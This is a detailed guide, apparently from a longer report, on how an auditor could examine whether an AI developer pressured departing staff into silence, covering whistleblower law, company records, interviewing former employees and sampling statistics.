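In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would create federal protection against retaliation for staff who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. It would also prevent employers from using an agreement to make staff waive these rights. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, so an auditor could use its definitions as a benchmark but not as a legal requirement.

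European Union law is clearer about former staff. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers, which member states put into effect through national laws, expressly protects people who report something they learned in a job that has since ended. Member states must penalise anyone who hinders or tries to hinder a report, or who brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower. No agreement can waive the directive's protections. The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for example when a person has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

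The directive protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a failure to do so can be a breach. A researcher in a developer's Paris office may have legal protection for a warning that a colleague in San Francisco could not give with the same protection. The directive does not apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London because Britain has left the EU. An auditor of an international company needs to know where each leaver worked before choosing the criterion.

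## Which company records reveal how departures were handled?

An auditor needs evidence of how the company handled each departure. Much of it already exists, because human resources, the share-plan administrators and the lawyers all keep records for their own purposes. Brundage and colleagues list approval emails, request tickets and escalation threads among the records that an AI developer could open to an auditor. Vox obtained OpenAI records of this kind in 2024, but only from people willing to leak them. An auditor with proper access can also examine departures that nobody complained about.

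### The list of departures

The auditor should start by asking payroll for a list of everyone who stopped receiving a salary during the period. HR's folder of signed exit agreements is a worse starting point because it leaves out people who refused to sign, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI. Payroll also omits some people, such as contractors and staff abroad whom another firm formally employs, so the auditor should compare it with the share register and the list of closed email accounts.

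*ISA (UK and Ireland) 501* (2009), a standard from the FRC, the British audit regulator, describes how financial auditors check stock in both directions. They pick items from the company's count and look for them in the warehouse, then pick items in the warehouse and look for them in the count. For departures, the auditor traces some names from HR's files to payroll and others from payroll to HR's files. The auditor will find a leaver whose HR file is missing only by starting from payroll.

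Safety teams are often small enough for the auditor to examine every departure. PCAOB rules allow this when, for example, the risk is significant and a smaller selection would not give enough evidence. A random sample will usually do for the rest of the company. The auditor may also want to pick out suspicious cases, such as a leaver who later received a legal letter, but should report them separately, because under PCAOB rules auditors cannot project results from hand-picked cases onto everyone else.

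### Emails and chat messages

For each departing employee, the auditor should collect every message that HR, the employee's manager, the lawyers or the share-plan team exchanged with or about that person. The messages should span from the first talk of leaving until at least a year after the last day, since a law firm wrote to Ruth, the fictional safety researcher, eight months after she signed. They must include messages to and from the employee's personal email address, because the company probably closed the work account when the employee left.

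A keyword search is quicker but misses too much. Ruth's employer told her that she would want everything in order before the share sale in spring, and a search for "equity", "vested" or "forfeit" would not find that sentence. Keyword searches also bring up the worst messages without showing how common they are. Ten alarming emails among 12 departures would be serious, but ten among 900 might come from one clumsy manager. A keyword search is more useful as a second pass over the whole mail system, to catch departures and guidance that the first collection missed.

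The auditor should take complete email threads, with attachments, from the mail archive instead of accepting forwarded extracts. The PCAOB considers original documents more reliable than copies, and evidence that auditors obtain directly more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.

The clearest sign of pressure in emails to a leaver is a signing deadline earlier than the one in the agreement. The auditor has to open the attachments to check this, because an early date may apply to the return of a laptop or an insurance form. Other signs are a warning about equity that goes beyond the equity plan's terms and a change of tone after the leaver mentions a lawyer. Internal chats can help explain the motive, for instance if a manager writes that someone "is going to be trouble" and HR then shortens her deadline. Even a complete email thread doesn't show what people said by phone before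 sending the messages, or how the leaver understood them.

### Scripts and guidance for managers

Guidance on how to talk to leavers may be in slides, a wiki page or saved replies in HR's ticketing software, so a request for "the offboarding policy" would miss most of it. The auditor should ask for every version of this guidance used during the period, with its edit history, and for the instructions behind any chatbot that answers leavers' questions.

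An instruction to mention equity only when a leaver hesitates would be a strong sign of pressure. So would an instruction to handle critics differently from other leavers. Advice to discuss shares by phone is harder to interpret, because HR may think a conversation is kinder and lets people ask questions. The guidance would be more reassuring if it also told staff to confirm the call in writing.

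An offboarding script is evidence of what the company wanted its staff to do, but some managers will never have opened it. The company may also have rewritten it after a complaint, so the edit history matters.

The edit history of OpenAI's exit paperwork template, together with the dates HR sent it out, would probably also settle when the company noticed its equity cancellation provision. Jason Kwon's leaked message implied that the team had caught it in April 2024. *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports that OpenAI said it noticed the problem in February and began updating its documents in April. It adds that papers dated as late as 29 April still had this type of language. If February is right, OpenAI kept using the terms for about two months after it knew they were wrong.

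### Electronic-signature logs

Many companies send contracts through an electronic-signature service, which records when each document was sent, opened and signed. The auditor should request this history for every exit agreement, including any that expired or that the company cancelled, since a cancelled first version may have had harsher terms.

The service is an outside firm, but the auditor will usually receive its data through the company. When external information arrives this way, the PCAOB requires auditors to find out how the company received it and to test either whether anyone modified it or the company's controls over it. As a simple precaution, the auditor can watch an administrator download the log.

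An audit can measure the time between sending an agreement and signing it, but the signing software's expiry setting can be just as revealing. An agreement may allow 21 days while the software closes the link after seven and sends a reminder every morning. Perhaps nobody thought to change the default, but the company still needs to fix it because the departing employee sees a shorter deadline.

A very quick signature can be harmless if the leaver negotiated the terms for weeks and the company uploaded only the final version. FindLaw's *EEOC Issues Final Regulation on ADEA Releases* explains that, under the federal rules on age-discrimination waivers, the time to consider generally runs from the employer's final offer. The auditor needs the date of that offer as well as the signature log, though neither shows why the leaver signed when she did.

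### Requests for more time

HR's tickets and emails should contain most requests for an extension, though managers may have dealt with some in conversation. For each recorded request, the auditor should note the first answer, the final answer, the reason and who decided.

The company's first answer to a request for more time matters because a company can routinely refuse at first and still have a record of granting extensions. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI always extended the deadline when a leaver challenged it. If so, a table of final outcomes would have made the company look flexible, even though a representative had initially refused and some leavers presumably gave up at that point. The auditor should check whether a lawyer wrote on the leaver's behalf between the first and final answers, because people who can afford a lawyer may get time that others do not.

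A company may have a good reason to refuse a request for more time, such as a share sale that closes on a fixed date. It should then be able to produce the timetable, and other leavers in the same position should have received the same answer. The company's records will not include anyone who wanted more time but was afraid to ask.

### Equity notices and invitations to sell

The auditor should ask the share-plan administrator for every notice sent to departing employees about vested equity, the share register before and after each departure, and the list of people invited to each tender offer. With these records, the auditor can compare people who signed with people who refused.

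Suppose an AI developer organised a share sale when 50 former employees still held shares, and it invited all 44 who had signed exit agreements but only two of the six who had refused. The company would need to explain the difference, and it might have a good reason. OpenAI required sellers in its October 2025 sale to have held their shares for two years, and a similar rule might account for all four missing invitations. The auditor can check whether the company invited anyone who had signed but failed the rule, which would show that the rule was not the real reason.

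Departing staff may have felt unsafe even if the register shows no problems, as OpenAI's warnings about equity illustrate. The auditor therefore also has to check the wording of the notices against the plan.

### Demand letters and threatened claims

The legal department should provide every message sent since the start of the period in which the company or its lawyers accused a former employee of a breach, reminded her of her duties or asked her to withdraw a statement. The request should include reminders because a polite one was enough to deter people in the recruiter experiment. The auditor also needs a list of claims that the company threatened or filed.

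The auditor can start with the dates of the company's letters to leavers. If the company sent a letter three days after a leaver appeared on a podcast, without identifying any secret she had disclosed, the letter looks like a response to criticism. If the company asked for the return of 4,000 downloaded files, it was more likely responding to a real breach. To test this, the auditor can check whether leavers who took files but never criticised the company received similar letters.

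Financial auditors have a procedure for finding legal claims. Under the FRC's 2009 standard, they must question management and in-house lawyers, read board minutes and correspondence with outside lawyers, and review legal expense accounts. They may also examine the invoices. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 501* (2022) keeps these duties. But financial auditors are looking for claims large enough to distort the accounts. A $3,000 letter to Ruth would be too small to interest them, though it was enough to end her public speaking. An auditor of offboarding should therefore set no minimum value for the claims they review.

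### Searching for missing records

An invoice from an outside law firm might contain the line "letter to former employee regarding continuing obligations, 1.5 hours". The legal department's list should include a matching letter. If a year's invoices show nine such entries and the list has only six letters, the company has to account for the other three. It may have decided not to send them, in which case the drafts should still exist.

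Invoices can be vague, and the company may black out the descriptions to protect legal advice, but the dates, hours and matter numbers are often enough to match an invoice to a departure. In-house lawyers do not send invoices, so the auditor should also search the legal department's outgoing mail for leavers' personal addresses.

The auditor can also write to the company's outside law firm. Under the FRC's procedure, management prepares a letter of inquiry, the auditor sends it, and the law firm replies directly to the auditor. The letter can attach the company's list of claims and ask whether the list is complete. For an offboarding audit, it would need to ask specifically about demand letters and reminders, since a lawyer might not count either as a claim.

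Counting the emails about each departure is a crude but useful check. If most departures produced between ten and thirty emails and one produced none, somebody may have deleted messages or moved the conversation to another app. The auditor should then ask for the retention settings and when they were last changed. It is common for a chat tool to erase everyone's messages after 30 days, but it would be more worrying if HR had turned this on a week after a departing employee complained.

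Financial auditors ask management to declare in writing that it has disclosed all known claims. An auditor of offboarding could request a similar declaration covering demand letters. It would be weak evidence that the company had disclosed every letter, but the executive who signed it would be personally responsible for its accuracy.

### Forty departures

Suppose an AI developer's exit agreement gives every departing employee 21 days to decide. Forty people left during the year, and the signature log shows that 28 of them signed within seven days. The log records only signing times, so it isn't enough to conclude that the company rushed that 70%. Someone may sign on the third day because she has already seen a lawyer, likes the terms and wants her severance pay.

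The auditor reads the emails for those 28 departures and finds that in 18 of them, a company representative told the leaver to sign before the 21 days promised in the agreement were up. In those 18 cases, the company did not follow its own terms, even if the leaver had already planned to sign that day.

The emails might also have legal consequences. According to a Federal Register notice on GovInfo, the US government's document site, a waiver of age-discrimination claims is valid only without "fraud, duress, coercion, or mistake of material fact". An older departing employee whom HR had wrongly told she had a week could argue that she made such a mistake. A court might disagree, especially if the correct period was on the first page.

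The other ten early signers received no such email. They may have chosen to sign early, which California's Government Code and the federal age rules both allow, or someone may have hurried them by phone. The auditor should record these ten cases as unexplained and try to interview the signers.

Twelve people took longer than a week to sign or never signed. An auditor needs their emails for comparison. Suppose three of the twelve had also received an earlier date and ignored it.

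| | Signed within seven days | Took longer or never signed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email set an earlier date | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| No such email | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Total | 28 | 12 | 40 |

The company therefore contradicted its agreement in 21 of 40 departures. Of the leavers who received an earlier date, 86% signed within a week, compared with 53% of the rest. If the emails had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 2.6% of the time.

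Of the 21 leavers who received an earlier date, 18 signed within a week. About 11 would have done so at the rate of the other leavers, so the emails may have hurried about seven people. That estimate is rough, because HR may have set earlier dates for people it knew were keen to finish. The count of 21 leavers who received an earlier date is safer to report because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

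If the 40 departures were a random sample from a larger number, say 400, the company probably set an earlier date in 37% to 67% of all departures, using a conventional 95% margin of error. If the auditor had chosen the 40 because of complaints, they could not validly calculate such a range.

### Spoken warnings and private files

Some of the most effective pressure never appears in an email. A calendar entry may show that HR called a departing employee at 2 p.m., and the signature log may show that she signed the agreement at 3:15 after leaving it unsigned for six days. That timing is a good reason to ask her and the HR caller about the call, but it is not evidence of a threat, because she might have asked a question and received a helpful answer.

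The auditor could sit in on exit meetings, but the PCAOB cautions that people may behave differently when someone is watching. With an auditor in the room, an HR employee is unlikely to hint that the leaver could lose shares. Under the PCAOB's rules, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, as a leaver's own note of a call does.

Companies have fair reasons to be careful with departure files, which may contain medical details, visa problems and performance reviews. Departing staff may not want a stranger to read them either. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors read sensitive material on company premises or on devices that the company monitors, and sharing some of it with only part of the audit team. The company can also replace each name with a number, but it has to use the same number for that person in payroll, the signature log, the emails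 and the share register so that the auditor can connect the records.

Alternatively, the company's internal auditors could read the files first. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that in-house arrangements reduce security exposure but may raise greater concerns about independence. That concern is serious here because internal auditors will eventually leave the company too, and may hold the same kind of equity as departing staff. An outside auditor should at least re-read a random sample of the files they cleared.

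### Legal advice and letters to opponents

Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. It allows people to ask lawyers frank questions, including whether their own conduct was illegal. A company's lawyers will probably invoke it when an auditor asks for the legal department's files, and some of those documents will be privileged.

Suppose the general counsel of Ruth's former employer emails the chief executive that the company would probably lose if it sued her. The company can normally withhold that email because it is legal advice. The company then has a law firm send Ruth a letter claiming that she has plainly broken her contract. The company may prefer not to hand over the letter, but it cannot properly call it privileged, because the letter was written to Ruth and she has a copy. A heading such as "confidential settlement communication"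 mainly limits how a court may use the letter as evidence, and does not turn it into legal advice to the company.

Copying a lawyer on an ordinary HR email does not turn it into legal advice. If an HR manager writes "tell her Friday is the deadline" to a colleague and a lawyer, the company should have to explain what legal advice anyone was asking for or giving.

The company may still have a real difficulty with privileged documents, because in the United States showing legal advice to an outside auditor can waive the privilege, which might let an opponent in court demand the same document. The auditor can instead ask for a list of withheld documents with the date, sender, recipients and type of each, and have an independent lawyer check whether the descriptions are plausible. The auditor may never learn whether the company knew its threat was weak, but the letter, its date and the remark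 that came before it are usually enough to assess the pressure on Ruth.

### How much access the 2026 proposals would give

Most work on outside access to AI developers is about their models. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) covers only closed models and systems, so it does not address questions such as who may read HR's mail. Brundage and colleagues have a much broader scope, which includes company governance.

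Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares the lowest of four assurance levels to the external evaluations that AI labs already use. The second level gives auditors governance records, interviews and information on past incidents. At the third, auditors could examine any process or decision and continuously access internal communications about safety and security.

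The audit contract should name payroll, offboarding emails, signature logs, equity notices and legal letters as records within its scope. An HR employee's email about shares, for example, is not obviously a communication about safety, and an auditor who waits until fieldwork to argue that it is within scope may well lose. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they learn more, which would help if the emails mentioned a document that nobody thought to request.

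In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were uncertain when third-level audits would become feasible, and suggested early 2027 at best. Much of the difficulty lies in monitoring models and computing power, which an offboarding audit does not need to do. A few people could read 40 departure files in a few weeks, so the main obstacle is getting the company's permission. A company could therefore reasonably grant this access as part of a second-level audit, which Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate would cost $1 million or more in total. At that level, however, auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a determined effort to hide messages could succeed.

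### When the company refuses access

Under the international standard reproduced in Masomo Msingi's *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor’s Report*, a financial auditor first asks management to lift a restriction on the audit that is likely to affect the opinion. If management refuses, the auditor generally has to tell the people who oversee management, usually the board. That step could be especially useful in an offboarding audit, since the directors may not know what HR has been telling departing staff.

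The auditor should also look for the same evidence elsewhere. If the company withholds its emails, leavers may have kept their copies. If that fails, the auditor has to limit the conclusion according to how much is missing. In financial audits, the auditor gives no opinion when the possible effects of missing evidence are both material and pervasive. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705* (2026), the current Irish standard, calls these effects pervasive if they are not confined to specific items, could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or are fundamental to readers' understanding of disclosures.

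In the example of the 40 departures, losing one manager's chat messages for two leavers would justify an exception in the report, but the auditor could still state that the company set an earlier date at least 21 times. If the company withheld all the emails, the auditor would have 28 early signatures with no explanation for any of them, and should decline to give an opinion on whether the company rushes departing staff.

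Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite the international standard as a precedent. But under that standard, the auditor reports a lack of evidence without concluding that the missing documents were damaging. The standard's more cautious approach seems right for offboarding, because a company may refuse out of a genuine, if exaggerated, fear about privacy. An unexplained refusal is more suspicious if the auditor has already offered to read the files on site with the names removed.

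Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports list anything excluded and why, including denied access. For the 40 departures, the report might state that the auditor asked for all emails to and about the leavers, and that the general counsel refused on privacy grounds and rejected an offer to remove the names. It might add that the auditor wrote to all 40 leavers and received copies from six. It should also state that the auditor could not determine whether the company shortened the signing period for the other 34.

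## How should former employees be interviewed, and how far can their accounts be relied on?

Company records leave out most phone calls and seldom show what former employees understood when they left or why they later kept quiet. An auditor has to interview them to find out. But many of the people most worth interviewing have reasons not to talk, and those who do talk may misremember or want to protect colleagues who stayed.

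### Choosing whom to interview

Suppose 120 employees have left an AI developer in three years, including 20 who worked on safety. An auditor wants to know how many of the 120 the company warned about their equity. The company offers to introduce a dozen who are happy to help. They probably left on good terms, so the auditor should choose interviewees from the payroll list instead.

The auditor should invite to interview all former employees who worked on safety, refused to sign an exit agreement or were dismissed, plus a random sample of the rest. People who refused to sign can describe how the company responded, which those who signed never found out.

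A company's exit-interview notes may contain nothing from the people it fired, some of whom may have been in a dispute about safety. Johns and Singer surveyed 57 human resources practitioners in Australia for *Don't Just Say Goodbye; It Doesn't Have to End This Way*. About four in five worked for employers that held exit interviews, but only around half of those employers interviewed everyone who left. Most of the others interviewed only people who had resigned.

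An auditor who interviews all the safety staff but only a sample of the others has to weight the answers to estimate a rate for the whole company. Suppose the auditor talks to all 20 safety staff and a random 25 of the other 100, and five of the safety staff and one of the others report an equity warning. That is six of 45 interviewees, or 13%, but each of the 25 represents four people, so the company-wide estimate is nine of 120, or 7.5%. The difference between the groups is more worrying, because a quarter of the safety staff reported a warning, compared with 4% of the others interviewed.

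The auditor should write to former employees at their personal addresses and receive the replies directly, so the company does not learn who took part. If privacy law prevents the company from handing over the addresses, an independent mailing firm can send the invitations.

### Permission to speak

Many leavers have promised never to discuss the terms on which they left, so the company has to give written permission before the interviews start. A suitable letter might read:

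> You may tell the auditor anything about your departure, including the terms of any agreement we offered you. The company and its affiliates will not treat this as a breach of any duty to them, and will not consider it in any decision about your equity or a future share sale. You do not need to tell us whether you took part.

The word "affiliates" matters because a separate company may control the shares, as at OpenAI. Someone with authority to bind all the companies should sign the letter. It should go to all 120 leavers, because anyone who had to ask for it would reveal that they were thinking of talking.

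A badly drafted letter could frighten the people it is meant to reassure, much as the polite reminder in the recruiter experiment seems to have done. If the company's lawyers add a paragraph about "continuing obligations", some former employees will remember only that paragraph. The auditor should draft the letter and approve the final version.

The permission can exclude technical secrets. A researcher can describe a phone call about her shares without explaining how a model works, and the interviewer should tell her so at the start. The company cannot release her from promises she made to anyone else, such as a new employer.

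### How candid are people who leave?

Most research on how candid departing employees are concerns exit interviews, in which employers ask them why they are leaving. The best-known study, by Zarandona and Camuso (1985), compared the reasons people gave when they left with the reasons they gave 18 months later, according to a review of the field, *A Diversity Exit Interview/Survey for the Military* (Knouse, 2001). *The Revolving Door Phenomena* (Sheridan, 2005) reports that the share who said they were leaving for a better-paid job fell from 38% to 12%, while the share who blamed poor management rose from 4% to 29%.

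These figures are second-hand, and the two accounts differ on whether the later questions were asked by phone or by post. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers, especially the 29%.

Zarandona and Camuso reasoned that people had no motive to distort their answers 18 months after leaving, and concluded that they had distorted the earlier ones they gave on leaving. This is plausible, but people can also change their minds in 18 months. Someone disappointed by her new salary might sincerely come to believe that her old manager was the real reason she left.

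Knouse also describes a 1969 study by Lefkowitz and Katz of a clothing manufacturer, in which 59% of respondents gave different answers in the exit interview and a later one. The most accurate answers came from people who had left for reasons unrelated to the employer, such as a spouse's job in another town.

People seem to hold back most when they have criticism to give. Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon (1988), in *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews*, asked 99 employees how they felt about 12 aspects of their work and how openly they would discuss each in an exit interview. On seven of the 12, including their immediate supervisor and the company's rules, employees with negative feelings expected to disclose less than those with positive feelings. Skeaton and Ford (2018), in *Exit Interviews*, found that people were less likely to disclose interpersonal problems than problems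 with job conditions. An HR employee's remark about someone's shares is probably closer to an interpersonal problem.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Making Exit Interviews Work*, from SHRM, an American association for HR professionals, describes research by Holtom on people who had left a retail bank and a government agency. He contacted 125 of them three to six months after they left. About 70% gave the same main reason for leaving as in their exit interview, and their top three reasons overlapped by 90%.

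This shows that most people's answers were stable, but they could still be untrue. The same article quotes a shop worker who had been poorly trained but, to avoid getting anyone into trouble, told her employer that she couldn't handle the cranky customers. She might well have told a follow-up caller the same thing.

Exit interviews may also make leavers feel better about the company. König, Richter and Isak, in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job. The 67 who had an exit interview reported more lasting commitment to their former employer and less willingness to complain about it. Whether someone got an interview depended on how they had resigned, so the interview may not have caused the goodwill. Still, a leaver whose last meeting was friendly may be less inclined to tell an auditor about earlier pressure, such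 as a short deadline.

HR staff may have too much faith in what departing employees tell them. Two thirds of the practitioners in the Australian survey thought departing employees were extremely honest in exit interviews, but only about 2% worked for an employer that checked with follow-up interviews.

These studies are about why people left, not whether anyone pressed them to stay silent. An audit interview resembles the later interviews in them because it takes place after the person has left. Zarandona and Camuso assumed that former employees had nothing left to lose, but a former AI researcher may still own shares that she can sell only with the company's consent.

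### An interviewer the leaver can trust

The interviewer should come from outside the company. Knouse cites research by Hinrichs showing that leavers give outside interviewers different answers than they give management. Of the Germans who had an exit interview, four in five were interviewed by their own supervisor, which is a poor arrangement if the supervisor is part of the problem.

An interviewer's independence may not be enough to get former employees to talk openly. Giacalone (1988), in *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview*, asked 99 workers to imagine that they had resigned. He told some to imagine that they liked and trusted the personnel manager who would interview them, and others that they did not. Those who imagined trusting the manager were more willing to talk about eight of 12 topics. Their imagined feelings about the company made a clear difference to only one topic.

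Giacalone inferred that an unknown interviewer might be of little help, and suggested letting leavers choose their interviewer. His experiment did not include an unknown interviewer, so this is only a guess, but offering a choice takes little effort. The auditor could propose two interviewers, one of whom knows AI safety work well, and should tell leavers who is paying for the audit.

In the Australian survey, 87.5% of exit interviews took place on the employee's last day, when she might still have been waiting for a reference. An interview a few months later is probably better, because she has less to fear but can still remember what people said. Auditors often cannot choose the timing, since they may be looking at departures from several years earlier. Knouse also mentions proposals to pay people for taking part. Any fee should be modest, come from the auditor and be the same for everyone,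 whatever they report.

### Asking for events before naming pressure

An interviewer who begins by asking about threats will get answers about threats. It is better to start with the order of events and move gradually to particular subjects. An interview of about an hour could use these questions:

1. Please take me through what happened, from when you first told anyone you might leave to your most recent contact with the company.
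2. Which documents did the company send you, and when?
3. How long did you think you had to decide, and how did you know?
4. What did anyone tell you about your shares?
5. What did you expect to happen if you didn't sign?
6. What has the company, or anyone acting for it, sent you since you left?
7. Is there anything about the safety of the company's work that you have decided not to tell a regulator, a journalist or anyone else? You don't need to tell me what it is.
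8. What led you to that decision?

Follow-up questions can be simple. In *Reaching a tipping point*, a study of nurse managers who had quit, the interviewer used prompts such as "Please tell me more" and "Can you give examples?" Four of the seven interviews were face to face and three were by phone, and the researchers found no difference in content. The study was small, but it suggests that an auditor can include people who have moved abroad by interviewing them by phone.

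Suppose the auditor interviews Omar, the invented engineer who heard from HR by phone that not signing "could affect" his shares. The auditor could ask a neutral question, such as "What did anyone tell you about your shares?", or a leading one, such as "Did HR threaten your equity?" The leading question may produce too many reports of threats, because an annoyed leaver may accept the word "threaten" when HR said something milder. It may also produce too few, because someone like Omar, whose caller was pleasant, could honestly reply that nobody threatened him. If asked the neutral question, he is more likely to repeat the caller's words, which the auditor can compare with the equity plan.

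Open questions can miss things, since some leavers may not think a passing remark worth mentioning. The interviewer should end by asking every interviewee directly whether anyone at the company mentioned equity, deadlines, secrecy or legal action. The notes should record whether the interviewee mentioned a warning unprompted or only when asked directly. The interviewer should also ask whether anyone offered more time or suggested seeing a lawyer, because asking only about bad treatment would bias the account against the company.

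The most important questions are about safety, because the length of a signing deadline doesn't show whether a leaver has kept quiet about a risk. Someone given seven days to sign may have spoken freely ever since, while someone given three weeks may have told nobody about a dangerous test result. A leaver's explanation of her silence is useful but not conclusive, because she may have had several reasons and remember the most flattering one.

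If a former employee mentions an email, the interviewer should ask for its date and sender before asking for a copy. She may have kept company files she was supposed to return, and the auditor can usually find the original in the mail archive.

### Anonymity in a small team

An auditor can keep a leaver's name out of the report, but in a small team the details may identify her anyway. Suppose four people left a team in one year. If the report describes a researcher who asked for another fortnight to sign and got a reply about the spring share sale, HR will know who she is. Removing the details does not always help, because a statement that all four people received warnings still reveals to the company what each of them told the auditor.

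SHRM's article acknowledges that small employers may find it harder to protect confidentiality. It also quotes an HR director who remembered a manager learning almost immediately that he had been criticized in an exit interview. The manager lost his temper in the office, which "chilled the entire workplace".

To make it harder for the company to identify who said what, the auditor can combine small teams, leave out exact dates and publish no figure for a group of fewer than, say, five people. Each leaver should also see the sentences that rely on her account before the company does, and be able to withdraw them. These precautions make findings vaguer, so the company will find them harder to answer or act on. In a team with four leavers, the auditor should tell them before the interview that the company may still guess who said what. The auditor should also explain when she might have to disclose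 her notes, for example under a court order.

Some former employees will agree to be identified. The market research magazine Quirk's describes a study in which interviewers offered anonymity to 300 former employees of a company. A sizeable share later agreed to have their name or branch office used, because they wanted to help the people who still worked there.

### Leavers with a lawyer or a live dispute

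The invitation should ask whether the former employee has a lawyer or is in a dispute with the company. If she has a lawyer, the auditor should contact her through that lawyer. American professional rules generally prevent the company's lawyers from discussing a dispute with someone they know has a lawyer, unless that person's lawyer agrees. An auditor hired by the company's lawyers would be wise to follow the same rule.

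An interview could harm a leaver's legal case against the company. If she tells the auditor that HR called on a Tuesday and later testifies that it was a Thursday, the company's lawyers may use the discrepancy against her. Her lawyer might therefore prefer written questions, or ask the auditor to wait until the case is over. The company, in turn, may worry that the interview will help her prepare her claim. A settlement may impose a new duty of silence, so the company's written permission to speak to the auditor should cover later agreements too. The interviewer can ask when the leaver first consulted a lawyer but should not ask what the lawyer advised.

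The auditor should not drop former employees who have hired a lawyer, because people who received a demand letter are presumably more likely than other leavers to have hired one. If someone with a lawyer cannot take part, the auditor should count them as a missing answer and keep them in the total.

### Errors in both directions

Former employees with a grievance may exaggerate, which can lead an auditor to overestimate the pressure on departing staff. Knouse describes employees who feel wronged and give a largely negative account. But a grievance can also lead an auditor to miss the pressure. SHRM notes that some badly treated employees keep their reasons for leaving to themselves because they think management does not deserve to know them.

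Loyalty more often leads people to understate problems than to overstate them. For *Exit Interviews*, Johns spoke to ten people leaving a publishing company in Sydney. All of them worried about how their comments might affect colleagues who stayed. One hoped his manager would give him a reference, and another thought she might want to come back. Johns worked in the company's HR department, which may also have made them more cautious with her. Loyalty can lead a leaver to overstate problems if the company has dismissed her friend and she wants to support his version of events.

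Later events can lead former employees to remember more pressure than there was, or less. Someone who read about OpenAI's exit papers in 2024 may now remember a vague comment about her shares as a threat, while someone who later sold her shares without difficulty may have forgotten a similar comment. If the comment was made on a call, the interviewer can ask what else was happening that week, since people often remember a call better if they can connect it to a holiday or a share sale.

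A former employee who still owns equity could lose money if the audit damages the company, and may also fear being excluded from the next share sale. Both give her reason to understate any pressure. If she is trying to recover cancelled shares, she has reason to overstate it. The interviewer should ask about her equity, any claims against the company and her current employer. Criticism is more credible if it could cost the speaker money, as Todor Markov's declaration against OpenAI could have done.

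Even an honest leaver with a good memory knows more about her own experience than about the company's motives or its treatment of others. Ruth can report what HR told her and that it frightened her, but she cannot know whether HR meant to frighten her or told everyone the same thing. If five leavers report the same phrase, the auditor should ask whether they have discussed their departures with each other, because former colleagues often stay in touch and the phrase may have spread through a group chat.

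### What 25 interviews can miss

Suppose the company warned 12 of its 120 leavers about their equity, and the auditor interviews 25 people chosen at random from all 120. The chance that the first interviewee is not one of the 12 is 108/120. If she isn't, the chance for the next is 107/119, and so on to 84/96 for the last. Multiplying the 25 fractions gives the chance of missing all 12:

108/120 × 107/119 × … × 84/96 ≈ 0.052

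The auditor would therefore miss the practice entirely about 5% of the time, which many auditors would accept. But slightly more than half the time, the sample would contain two or fewer of the 12, so an auditor who hears only one or two such accounts should not dismiss them as isolated.

The 5% figure also depends on all 25 agreeing to talk and on everyone who received a warning reporting it. If each person who received a warning had a 50% chance of mentioning it, the auditor would hear of no warnings 26% of the time.

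A random sample is less likely to detect pressure if only a few people experienced it. If the company had warned only three leavers, 25 randomly chosen interviews would have a 49% chance of missing all three. The auditor would need 76 interviews to reduce that chance below 5%. If the three worked on safety, the auditor could find them by interviewing the 20 people who left the safety teams.

### When half the leavers do not answer

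The auditor could avoid sampling error by inviting all 120 leavers, but some would not answer. If 60 answer and six of them report a warning about equity, the rate is 10%. That is a good estimate for all 120 only if the 60 who did not answer had similar experiences.

An auditor who takes the six reports as true but assumes nothing about the 60 people who stayed silent can conclude only that the true share is between 5% (six of 120, if the company warned none of the silent 60) and 55% (66 of 120, if it warned all of them). Both ends of the range are unlikely, but it is hard to tell whether the 10% found among those who answered is too high or too low, because people may stay silent out of fear or because they are content and have nothing to report.

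A 50% response rate among leavers would not be unusually low. According to *Healthcare workforce mobility and organisational turnover in Sweden, 2014–2024*, about 60% of leavers answered the exit survey of a regional employer with more than 50,000 staff. In *Testing job wellbeing indicators among community behavioral health workers*, 35 of 61 leavers answered. Quirk's called a 33% cooperation rate "extremely high". At that rate, 40 of the 120 leavers would answer. If four of them reported a warning, the share of all leavers who were warned could be anywhere from 3% to 70%, depending on the 80 who did not answer.

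The best way to narrow the range is to reach more people. Suppose the auditor phones the silent 60 and persuades 30 of them to talk, and three of those 30 report a warning. There are now nine reports from 90 people, and the range shrinks to between 7.5% and 32.5%. Some people who refuse an interview may answer one written question, such as whether anyone at the company mentioned their equity while they were deciding whether to sign. Knouse cites some evidence that people are more comfortable with a computerised exit survey than with a live interviewer.

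Company emails can raise the lower end of the range if they show that a former employee who never answered was warned. They cannot lower the upper end, because someone whose emails contain no warning may have been warned by phone.

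## How should an auditor decide when the documents and the accounts disagree?

A company's files often don't match what its former employees say in interviews. The exit agreement may promise that leavers keep their shares, while several leavers remember someone telling them the opposite. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor who gets inconsistent evidence from two sources has to do the extra work necessary to resolve the matter and consider whether it affects the rest of the audit. The auditor therefore shouldn't believe the documents just because they are easier to check.

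The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, gives more detailed guidance in *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The Yellow Book covers performance audits, which examine how well an organisation does something rather than whether its financial accounts are right. It does not bind an auditor of a private AI developer, but its rules on evidence suit an offboarding audit well.

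### The parts of a finding

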